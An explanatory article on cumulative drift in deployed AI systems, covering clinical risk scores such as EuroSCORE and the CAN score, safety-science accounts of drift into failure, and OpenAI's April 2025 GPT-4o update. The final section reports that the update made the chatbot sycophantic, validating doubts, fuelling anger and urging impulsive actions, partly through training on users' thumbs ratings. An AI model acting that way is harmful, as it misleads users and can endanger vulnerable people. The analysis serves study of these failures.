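# Cumulative drift in deployed AI systems

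## What cumulative drift is and how small changes add up

Drift in a deployed AI system is an unintended change in its behaviour or accuracy over time. Cumulative drift builds up from changes that are each too small to cause concern. A hospital's risk score may lose a little accuracy every year as its patients change, or a chatbot may become slightly more flattering with every revision, until the system is quite different from the one its users first agreed to use. People already rely on a deployed system for real work, so they are the ones harmed, and they often can't say when the drift began.

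Drift can result from changes that were all deliberate. If a company shortens its chatbot's answers and they also leave out warnings, which nobody wanted, the missing warnings are drift. Some drift appears in a single day because of a bad update or a faulty server, and is not cumulative.

### Where a deployed system can change

A chatbot can change in more places than most AI systems. Its core is a language model, a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. The developer first trains the network to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents, which sets its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output). The developer then trains it to act as an assistant, partly on example answers written by people and partly with a reward signal, a score used to make some responses more likely than others. The score can come from human raters, from a second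 network that predicts their ratings, or from an automatic check such as whether a program runs. After release, the weights normally stay fixed until the developer replaces them with an updated version, usually after more training of the same kind.

The company that offers the chatbot to users, called the operator, steers it further with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before any user writes to it. The operator can change the system prompt in minutes, without any training. When a user asks something, the model receives the system prompt, the conversation so far and any documents as one long text, called its context. Anything in the context can affect the answer. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for instance by running commands and reading the results, and each step adds to its context.

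A system can drift even if nobody changes the model, because the cases it receives can change. This is called input drift. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model that estimates the risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts among patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. In a typical month of its first year, staff would have had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital began running the model on a much broader group of patients, and the figure jumped to 136. Among the original group it was 22, so the model seems to have been about as good as before. The example isolates input drift, though the change happened in one step and resulted from the hospital's own decision.

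Concept drift is a change in how inputs relate to the correct answer. Davis and colleagues also tracked a score that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The ratio of actual to predicted readmissions varied without a significant trend for two and a half years, then may have started to fall in the last year. A falling ratio could mean that the hospital had got better at keeping people well, or that the score had become miscalibrated. If care improves, both are true in a sense, because a patient with the same record now has a lower risk than the score predicts. That gap is useful to a hospital that uses the score to measure its own care, but it is a problem for a doctor using the score to make a decision about one patient.

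Behaviour drift is a change in how the system responds to the same inputs, caused by a change in the model, the infrastructure that runs it or the operator's instructions. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes how providers of hosted models, which run on the provider's computers and are used over the internet, update weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address that customers' software calls. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) separates two cases that look identical to the customer. In "version drift", the provider keeps the model but changes its delivery, such as the safety filters or default settings. In "product drift", the provider replaces or withdraws the model that the name used to refer to. Editing the system prompt has the same visible effect as either, since the same question gets a different answer.

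Goal drift occurs when an agent departs from the goal it was given during one long task. It can occur without anyone updating or editing the system. As the agent works, its context fills with files, error messages and its own earlier output, so the original instruction becomes a small part of a long text. Goal drift takes hours, while other forms of drift usually take weeks or years.

### How small changes become large

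The simplest form of cumulative drift is additive accumulation, in which small effects in the same direction add up to a large one. If each of ten updates makes a chatbot's average answer 12 words longer, the average answer ends up 120 words longer. Undoing any one of the updates shortens the average answer by 12 words.

Changes can also interact, which means that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1% of risky requests and a separate filter stops 90% of those answers, so that users see a harmful answer in 0.1% of cases. An update that raises the chatbot's rate to 3% would raise the final rate to 0.3%. Loosening the filter so that it stops only 70% of harmful answers would, on its own, have the same effect. If the two increases simply added up, the rate after both changes would be 0.5%. It would actually be 0.9%,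 because each change triples the rate. Two teams that tested only their own changes could each correctly measure a rise of 0.2 percentage points and still badly underestimate the combined rise.

Accident investigators know this pattern well. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) maps the decisions behind the capsizing of a car ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium. A shipyard had added equipment weight, truck companies routinely overloaded, and the ship carried too many passengers. Managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge and were pushing to save time, and the docking procedure had changed. People in different departments made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money or time locally, and none of them could see the full set of decisions.

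A feedback loop is a process in which a system's outputs shape its later inputs or training. Davis and colleagues describe how a successful medical tool can create one. The model flags a patient as high-risk, doctors treat the patient, and the feared outcome doesn't happen. The hospital's records now include a patient with alarming features who did fine. If the model is retrained on enough of these records, it will rate those features as harmless, and the flags and the treatment they prompted will begin to disappear.

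Unlike the other two mechanisms, a loop may need only one small change to cause cumulative drift. If each round of retraining returns an error 20% larger than the one that went in, an initial error of 0.5 points exceeds 4 points after twelve rounds. Loops can also shrink errors. If each round returns an error 20% smaller, the same half point falls to about 0.03 after twelve rounds. Someone who finds that outputs feed back into training therefore can't conclude much about drift without estimating whether the loop amplifies errors.

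### When small changes cancel out

Whether many small changes add up to a large one depends on how often they push in the same direction. Suppose each update moves a quality score up or down by *s* points, with equal odds and independently of the others. The ups and downs largely cancel, and after *n* updates the typical distance from the starting point (the standard deviation) is *s*√*n*. If all the updates push the same way, the distance is *sn*. After 16 updates of 0.5 points each, the typical distance is 2 points if the directions are random, and the distance is 8 points if they are all the same. After 100 updates, these distances grow to 5 and 50 points.

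Real updates probably fall in between, with a lot of scatter and a slight lean. If the average shift per update is *m* and the random scatter around it is *s*, then after *n* updates the lean contributes *mn* and the scatter contributes *s*√*n*. The lean's contribution is larger once *n* exceeds (*s*/*m*)². For example, with a scatter of 0.5 points and a lean of 0.1, too small to notice in a single release, each contributes 2.5 points after 25 updates. After 100 updates, the lean contributes 10 points and the scatter 5.

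How much small updates add up therefore depends largely on whether something pushes them in the same direction. Often something does, because the same team picks the updates using the same score and under the same commercial pressure, so any side effect of scoring well tends to recur. But when users complain and the next update corrects the fault, the total change can be even smaller than the square-root rule suggests. A long list of small updates is weak evidence of cumulative drift unless someone can identify what was pushing them in a common direction.

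### Fixed and rolling baselines

Even steady drift in one direction is easy to catch if testers use a fixed baseline, meaning they compare every later version with one reference version or its results. With a rolling baseline, they compare each version only with the one before it.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant passes 95% of a developer's tests, and the developer blocks any update that loses more than 1 point against the previous version. The next twelve updates each lose 0.8 points.

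| After update | Pass rate | Failure rate | Loss against previous version | Loss against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 5.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 93.4% | 6.6% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 85.4% | 14.6% | 0.8 | 9.6 |

All twelve updates pass. The pass rate ends at 85.4%, which may not sound terrible, but users experience the failures, and those have nearly tripled. The same 1-point tolerance against a fixed baseline would have blocked the second update. (The example ignores measurement noise. On a test of 1,000 cases a fall of 0.8 points could easily be luck, so real detection needs statistical tests.)

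Developers still have decent reasons for the rolling comparison. Users have the previous version today, and the practical question is usually whether the new one is better. A fixed baseline also becomes outdated. A test set from two years ago may no longer resemble what people ask, and the tests will flag a deliberate change of behaviour at every release until somebody resets the baseline. Each reset is a small move back towards a rolling baseline, so it matters who is allowed to make one and for what reasons.

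Neither baseline helps much if the only measure is an overall score. A category that makes up 5% of a test can fall from 95% to 75% and lower the overall score by only one point. Chishti and colleagues saw something similar when they ran 25 prompts on seven of Anthropic's Claude models. Code for database queries and authentication stayed stable across the models, but tasks that required strictly formatted output got worse in several of them. They ran each prompt by hand only three to five times, so the result is weak evidence about Claude in particular, but it supports their advice to set a separate threshold for each kind of task.

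### Small losses over a long task

The second illustration shows how a small drop in an agent's per-step reliability can cause a much larger drop in its success on long tasks. This example assumes a task of 200 steps that succeeds only if every step does, with steps failing independently. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*²⁰⁰. Lowering *p* from 99.9% to 99.5% therefore reduces the chance of completing the task from about 82% to about 37%.

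If the decline happens over four updates that each lower the success rate of a single step by a tenth of a percentage point, task success falls from 82% to 67%, then 55%, 45% and 37%. A customer who hands over whole tasks would notice this quickly, but a developer who tests single steps would have trouble seeing it, since the first update raises the expected number of failures in 1,000 trials from one to two.

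A similar loss can occur without any update. If a filling context lowered an agent's reliability evenly from 99.9% at the first step to 99.5% at the last, the agent would complete about 55% of such tasks.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, which is probably too pessimistic. An agent that gets 99.5% of steps right makes an average of one error per 200-step task, but if the errors are concentrated in a third of the tasks, the other two thirds have none. Agents can also notice and repair a mistake, so a failed step doesn't always make the task fail. The figures show how sharply a small drop in per-step reliability can reduce success on long tasks, but they shouldn't be used to forecast how any actual agent will perform.

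### The idea's origin in safety science

The idea that organisations slide into accidents by small steps is older than the AI systems it now describes. Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, described work as movement within a space bounded by bankruptcy, intolerable workload and accidents. People constantly vary how they do their jobs, which he compared to the Brownian movement of gas molecules. This variation alone would not push work in any particular direction, but managers seek lower costs and workers seek less effort, so work is likely to migrate systematically towards the limit of safe practice. He added that where a system has several layers of defence, breaching one has no visible effect, so the layers tend to decay unnoticed.

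The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how a group's standard can move without the group noticing. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed, and engineers had seen erosion in those seals for years. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, recounts how they judged each anomaly safe to fly, and how each safe return then strengthened the belief that it was. She calls this the normalization of deviance. After the loss of a second shuttle, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) likened the engineers' record of past flights to an "elastic waistband" that expanded to hold larger and larger deviations. (This isn't independent support: according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan largely wrote that chapter.)

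Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human factors in aviation, called the process "drift into failure", later the title of a book. In *Why we need new accident models*, he traces the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in 2000 to a worn screw assembly in the tail. In the 1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1985 the interval was 700 hours, then 1,000, 1,200 and 1,600, and from 1996 it was eight months, or about 2,550 hours. Each approved interval became the starting point for the next extension, as with a rolling baseline. Dekker describes small increments, but the interval had at least doubled by 1985, and the last extension lengthened it by more than half. The recovered screw also showed no sign of adequate greasing at the previous service, so poor or missed greasing may have contributed along with the long interval.

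These writers largely accept the objection that drift is easy to see in hindsight. Vaughan stresses that the warning signs at NASA were mixed, weak or routine when they appeared, and the Columbia board says of the decisions to keep flying: "Taken one at a time, each decision seemed correct." Hindsight can make it unfair to blame engineers, but it also makes it hard to tell how often drift ends in failure. Organisations loosen and tighten rules all the time, so anyone who works backwards from a crash will find a run of loosened rules, while the runs that ended harmlessly are not investigated. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are open to the same slide, but concedes that its historical cases show how the process works and not how often it ends in failure. Its argument for AI rests on analogy, without a measured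 rate.

Hindsight is less of a problem when someone has fixed the reference and the tolerance in advance, because anyone can then check for drift before an accident by comparing two sets of results. The airline's mechanics had a measurement of this kind, since they periodically gauged the play between screw and nut, a direct sign of wear, but nobody required them to record the readings. Even a record might not have been enough, because by Dekker's account the readings varied widely from one check to the next.

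## Medical risk scores whose patients changed

Heart surgeons have used EuroSCORE since 1999 to estimate a patient's chance of dying in hospital after an operation. It combines facts about the patient, such as age or a recent heart attack, with the type of operation, and gives each a weight that stays fixed until someone publishes a new version. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe its performance on 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the rate EuroSCORE predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6%.

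The predictions rose because patients were older, more of them had recently had a heart attack, and fewer came for a coronary bypass alone. Surgeons may also have become more willing to operate as anaesthesia and aftercare improved. Those improvements presumably helped more patients survive, but the score's weights didn't account for them. Input drift therefore raised the predictions while concept drift lowered the real risk. If the score's error had stayed as it was in 2001, about 5.6% of patients would have died when the score predicted 7.6%. The actual figure was half that, so a patient with a given score was, on average, roughly half as likely to die at the end of the decade as at the beginning.

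The gap between predicted and actual death rates seems to have widened gradually. In *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, a national series from 2002 to 2016, the average predicted death rate for patients in their seventies rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while the actual rate fell from 5.1% to 3.0%, with a clear trend across the years in both.

### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is a score's ability to rank patients who die above those who survive. Researchers usually measure it with the c-statistic (also called the AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and outcomes. If a score is well calibrated, about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% die.

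EuroSCORE's calibration got much worse, with the ratio of actual to predicted deaths falling from about three quarters to little more than a third. Its c-statistic, which measures how well the score ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Calibration can worsen without changing the c-statistic because doubling every prediction, for example, leaves the order of the patients unchanged. A hospital that monitored only the c-statistic would therefore not have noticed the problem.

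A hospital can decide which patients to see first from a ranking alone, but a patient deciding whether to have surgery needs an accurate estimate, since they might accept a 3% risk of death and refuse an 8% one. In an example from Van Calster and colleagues, a doctor suggests a biopsy whenever the predicted risk of serious prostate cancer reaches 10%. If the model overestimates risk, many of those biopsies are unnecessary. Poor calibration also distorts comparisons between hospitals. At the end of the EuroSCORE period, a hospital with typical patients and a death rate of 5% would have looked better than expected against a prediction of 7.6%, even though 5% was nearly twice the average.

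More flexible models can have the same problem. Van Calster and colleagues also describe models that predicted acute kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals. Some were logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of patient factors into a probability, and others were more flexible random forests or neural networks. Researchers built them on admissions from 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012, a period in which the rate of injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The c-statistics stayed at roughly 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated the risk.

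Updating the model is the obvious remedy, but it often takes a long time. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, point out that EuroSCORE II arrived some 13 years after the original, and that updates tend to come at arbitrary times and depend on funding. Even a new model can start out of date. If an outcome becomes steadily more common during five years of data collection, a standard model will be calibrated to the middle of those years. Leaving a model alone for a while also has advantages, because comparisons between hospitals need a common standard, and constant updating could give a patient whose condition hasn't changed a different risk from one visit to the next.

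The EuroSCORE website attributes the need for another recalibration to calibration drift, and according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, researchers have recently developed a third version. Dutch data on the second version don't show much drift, though. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, analysed 103,404 operations from 2013 to 2019 and found that EuroSCORE II overestimated deaths throughout. The patients changed considerably, with planned operations falling from 75% to 54% of the total, yet the score's performance did not change substantially. An error that is present from the start and stays about the same size is a poor fit between the score and Dutch hospitals, and not drift. (More than a third of the patients lacked at least one value, which the researchers had to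 fill in statistically.)

### A sudden drop in the CAN score

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score called Care Assessment Needs (CAN) to estimate each patient's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied version 2.5, a logistic regression that the agency trained on records from 2016 and put into service in January 2019. They took each patient's last score of the year, every December from 2016 to 2020, and checked the outcome the following March, which gave them 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. They recalculated all the scores with the original weights, including those for years before the model was in use, so they tested one unchanged model on five successive years.

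CAN converts each predicted risk into a percentile from 0 to 99. The main analysis treated patients at or above the 90th percentile as high-risk, so it flagged about a tenth of patients each year, however ill they were as a group. Precision, the share of flagged patients who went into hospital or died, fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. The false positive rate, the share of patients flagged among those who neither went into hospital nor died, rose from 8.5% to 8.8% over the same period.

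Kolla and colleagues calculate that this rise amounts to 18,288 additional false positives. The study's figures imply about 470,000 false positives in the final year, so this is an increase of only about 4%.

The yearly figures show when the change happened. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the score flagged. The sensitivity and precision below are calculated from the study's rounded counts, so they can differ slightly from the published values.

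| Score from December | Outcome checked in March | Patients with the outcome | Average predicted risk | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2017 | 3.76% | 3.7% | 48.4% | 18.2% |
| 2017 | 2018 | 3.88% | 3.8% | 48.2% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 2019 | 3.89% | 3.9% | 47.3% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 2020 | 3.13% | 3.9% | 50.2% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 2021 | 2.97% | 3.7% | 47.8% | 14.2% |

Precision held at about 18% for three years, then fell by 2.7 points in one year and by another 1.5 in the next. This looks much more like an abrupt drop than a gradual decline, which makes CAN a weak example of cumulative drift. Kolla and colleagues found no significant change in any measure between the 2016 and 2018 scores, and they measured the effect of the pandemic by comparing the 2019 and 2020 scores. Neither comparison covers the largest drop, between the 2018 and 2019 scores, which shows up only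 in the comparison that covers the whole period.

### Why precision fell

CAN remained about as good at finding the patients who would go into hospital or die, but there were fewer of them to find. The share of all patients who are both flagged and have the outcome equals sensitivity times prevalence (the share of patients with the outcome). Dividing by the share of patients flagged gives the precision:

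precision = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ share flagged

For the 2016 scores, this is 48.4% × 3.76% ÷ 9.99%, or 18.2%. Changing only the prevalence, to the final year's 2.97%, lowers the result to 14.4%. The actual figure that year was 14.2%, so the fall in prevalence accounts for about 3.8 of the 4.0 percentage points lost.

Falling sensitivity may have contributed more to the loss of precision towards the end. Sensitivity fell from 50.2% to 47.8% between the 2019 and 2020 scores, which accounts for roughly half of that year's loss. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the score missed 3,534 more veterans as a result, although their confidence interval for the change includes zero.

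Kolla and colleagues found that 19 of the CAN score's inputs had shifted markedly, mostly during the pandemic. These included hospital admissions, office visits, telehealth use and several laboratory and vital-sign measurements. They retrained the model on the 2016 records without the inputs they suspected of causing drift, but the drift was no smaller. The outcome had also become rarer, which helps explain this result. Any score that flags a tenth of patients will lose precision when that happens, unless it identifies a much larger share of the remaining cases. To keep its precision at 18.2%, CAN would have needed to identify 61% of cases in the final year instead of 48%.

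The paper's abstract nevertheless calls demographic, health care use and laboratory variables significant contributors to drift. The retraining result gives that claim little support. It doesn't rule the claim out, because inputs tend to change together and the ones left in the model may carry much of the same information. The average predicted risk points towards concept drift instead. It was 3.9% for both the 2018 and 2019 scores, so the veterans' records didn't look any healthier, but fewer of them were hospitalised or died. Kolla and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

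It's less clear why the outcome became rarer. Kolla and colleagues link the change to the pandemic, when quarantine measures may have kept people out of hospital. If so, some of the new false positives were probably people whom the score had rightly identified as ill but who stayed at home. But the dates don't fit the first drop very well. A 90-day period that begins at the end of December 2019 ends in late March 2020, and the US declared a national emergency only on 13 March. If admissions and deaths had halved from that day on, the total for the period would have fallen by about a tenth, but it fell by a fifth. Something besides the pandemic probably contributed, perhaps a change in how the agency recorded admissions or in where veterans went for care, but the study can't establish what it was.

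In the last two years the average predicted risk was about a quarter too high. Recalibrating the model by scaling its predictions down would have corrected the average, but the same veterans would have remained in the top tenth, so the false positives would have been the same. The agency could have raised precision by flagging fewer people, but it would then have missed more of those who were hospitalized or died.

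The score's overall accuracy, the share of patients it classified correctly, was 89.9% in both the first year and the last. As the outcome became rarer, the score correctly flagged fewer patients and correctly left more unflagged, and the two changes cancelled out. Accuracy is a poor measure for a rare outcome because a score that flagged nobody would have been correct for 97% of patients in the final year.

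### Effects on care

The study looked at a quality measure adapted from one the agency uses, and didn't measure harm to patients. The quality measure was the share of high-risk veterans who had a visit for palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms of serious illness. That share looks fairly stable, at 2.9% in 2018, 2.6% in 2019 and 2.8% in 2020, but false positives rose from 82% to 86% of all high-risk veterans, and from 61% to 69% of those who had a visit.

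Those figures imply that, in both 2018 and 2020, about 6% of flagged veterans who went on to enter hospital or die had a palliative visit, compared with about 2.2% of the false positives. So the quality measure fell slightly between those years because of a change in who counted as high-risk, not a change in how often either group received care. A manager who saw only the overall measure could easily have concluded that the service had got worse. A larger fall in precision could produce a larger misleading decline. The visits to false positives may still have been useful, because people can benefit from palliative care without going into hospital or dying in the next three months.

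Kolla and colleagues list several other limits. They studied one health system and one version of the score. They also used a single December score per patient each year, so the study can't show changes within a year or seasonal swings in the outcome.

### Other clinical tools in use

Estimates of how often deployed models get worse depend on which models are studied. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review, cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. The review warns against reading this figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade, and describes degradation as a potential risk, not an inevitable one.

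*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the best recent evidence of gradual decline. Kopanitsa followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. Kopanitsa measured calibration partly by its slope, which is ideally 1 and drops below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. For a model that predicts transfers to intensive care, the slope was 1.01 in validation, 0.88 in the first six months of use and 0.71 afterwards. Its c-statistic fell more slowly, from 0.82 to 0.81 and then 0.78. For a system based on medical images, the c-statistic fell from 0.86 to 0.79, but calibration held up better than in the other systems.

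Changes in patient demographics had little to do with the decline. It was more closely associated with missing and late data, such as recent vital signs or laboratory results that hadn't reached the record when the model ran. A model's inputs can therefore drift even when the patients stay much the same, because it only receives their records. The study has a single author and anonymises the systems, and the association it shows between trends doesn't prove that missing data caused the decline. Part of the early drop may also be a one-off loss from the move from validation data to live data.

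A change in the mix of patients can lower a model's c-statistic even if the model works as well as before for each patient. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest but statistically significant fall for a model that predicts death after surgery. The developers trained the model on inpatients and outpatients, but the live test covered surgical inpatients. Patients who resemble one another are harder to rank, as Van Calster and colleagues explain, so leaving out the outpatients could account for some of the fall.

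A score's usefulness can depend heavily on the hospital using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a model made by Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, at four US health systems. The model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With the threshold set at each site to catch 60% of cases, precision ranged from 13% to 26%. Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where it occurred in 1.8% of the hospital visits analysed and precision was 20%. At the University of Michigan, sepsis occurred in 4.1% of visits, but precision was only 13% because the model flagged a much larger share of the patients without sepsis. Lower prevalence is sure to reduce precision only if other things stay equal, as they nearly did for CAN.

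Some tools show no detectable drift. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, monitored a model at Amsterdam's university hospitals that predicts whether a blood culture will reveal bacteria. From October 2021 to September 2022, they checked its performance every month with control charts, which flag figures outside their normal range. The share of patients admitted to hospital moved outside that range, and about one patient in ten had COVID-19, which was absent from the training data. The model's c-statistic averaged 0.78 and never triggered an alarm. Doctors never saw the model's predictions, so the predictions could not create a feedback loop.

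However, the charts could easily have missed a slow decline, even one as large as the 0.04 drop in c-statistic that Kopanitsa measured in the intensive-care model. The year's 3,035 visits averaged about 34 positive cultures a month, while Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that testing a model takes at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. With so few cases, the monthly c-statistic ranged from 0.68 to 0.86.

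## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, whose parts looked good separately

The medical scores went wrong while their weights stayed fixed. ChatGPT runs on models whose weights its developer, OpenAI, replaces every few months, and one of these updates made the chatbot so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear when the situation calls for correction or doubt. (Agreement alone isn't sycophantic, since users are often right.)

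According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

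The best-known examples were silly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), mentions a user who asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. But OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Someone who is angry or close to a rash decision may well act on encouragement.

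Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. The April update can't be blamed for all of this, because it was available for only a few days, while the troubling conversations had begun by March and continued through the summer.

### How OpenAI assembled the update

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, it retrained the model using several reward signals with different weights. Staff tested many minor adjustments to this process independently, then combined them into one model and evaluated it. The April adjustments included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI said that together they may have made the model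 sycophantic.

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought this had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It's not entirely clear how new this use of the data was. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs data as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. But Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's longer account, was surprised that the company had apparently not used the data this way before, despite having collected it for years.

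Later research suggests that ratings favour agreement in some settings and not in others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer was 8.6 percentage points higher than the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The margin was 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's votes are probably more like the ratings from ChatGPT's buttons, so OpenAI's suspicion is reasonable.

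Memory lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested something similar by placing a short profile of an invented user directly before that user's question. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, and only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Real memories are messier than these profiles, so the figures don't show how much memory contributed in April.

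OpenAI never explained how fresher data might have contributed, but training examples can affect sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at successive training stages of three small open models. After training on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after training on preferences between answers, and the preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. This weakens the common view that human ratings are the main source of sycophancy. It is less relevant to the April update, where the question is why one version was so much more sycophantic than the version before it.

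### How the main reward signal could lose its hold

OpenAI suggested that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It didn't describe that signal or publish any weights.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how this could happen. In its idealised model, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Sycophancy increases if answers that endorse a user's false belief are overrepresented among high-reward answers. A signal that only slightly favours agreement can therefore do damage by cancelling out the advantage that another signal gives to candid answers.

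Two changes that are tolerable separately could interact badly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to flatter or to be candid, β is 1, and the primary signal scores candid answers 5 points higher. After training, the model flatters in 0.7% of cases. Adding either of two further signals, each favouring flattery by 2 points, raises this to 4.7%. Adding both raises it to 27%, compared with about 9% if the two separate increases were simply added together.

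Some experimental evidence supports the first half of this story, that a well-meant reward can raise sycophancy a little. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose grading instructions emphasised a value such as supportiveness or empathy, and compared it with a version whose judge favoured the opposite. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasised values and 36.9% with their opposites, a gap of 3 points, up from 0.3 at step 10. Each run used only one value, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when several such rewards combine.

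### What each check measured

OpenAI evaluated the combined model as well as its parts, and the combined model passed those evaluations too. Testing the parts separately therefore can't fully explain why OpenAI released the update.

The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Research on related problems such as emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so such a test was feasible.

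The safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users and checked the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Most of these tests were not designed to detect whether the model would approve a bad idea from a user without malicious intent. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress, and a poor result would not normally block a launch.

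Expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model, came closest to catching the fault. Some said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users with over-the-top language, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if that discussion never reached the formal review, but the warning sounds much clearer in the second.

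The last check was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their behaviour with other users'. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. Users preferred the update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to employees who spoke to the Times. OpenAI launched it based on these results and later called that the wrong decision.

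A good result in this kind of A/B test is weak evidence against sycophancy, because people who enjoy flattery will rate it highly and return for more. This test was also not fully independent of the training, because the update had been trained partly on thumbs ratings. A good score on them might only have meant that the training had worked.

Averages also hide rare harms. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test group of 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. If a new version made all 70 worse and pleased most of the others, the average rating would still go up.

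Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. That seems right in hindsight, but "slightly off" is a vague reason to hold back a model that most users seem to like. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so it's hard to know how much weight the warning deserved at the time.

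### Whether the parts really interacted

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". The obvious test is an ablation, which removes one change to measure its effect. For example, OpenAI could retrain the model without the thumbs signal and measure how much less sycophantic the model became. The company does not appear to have published such a test for any of the changes.

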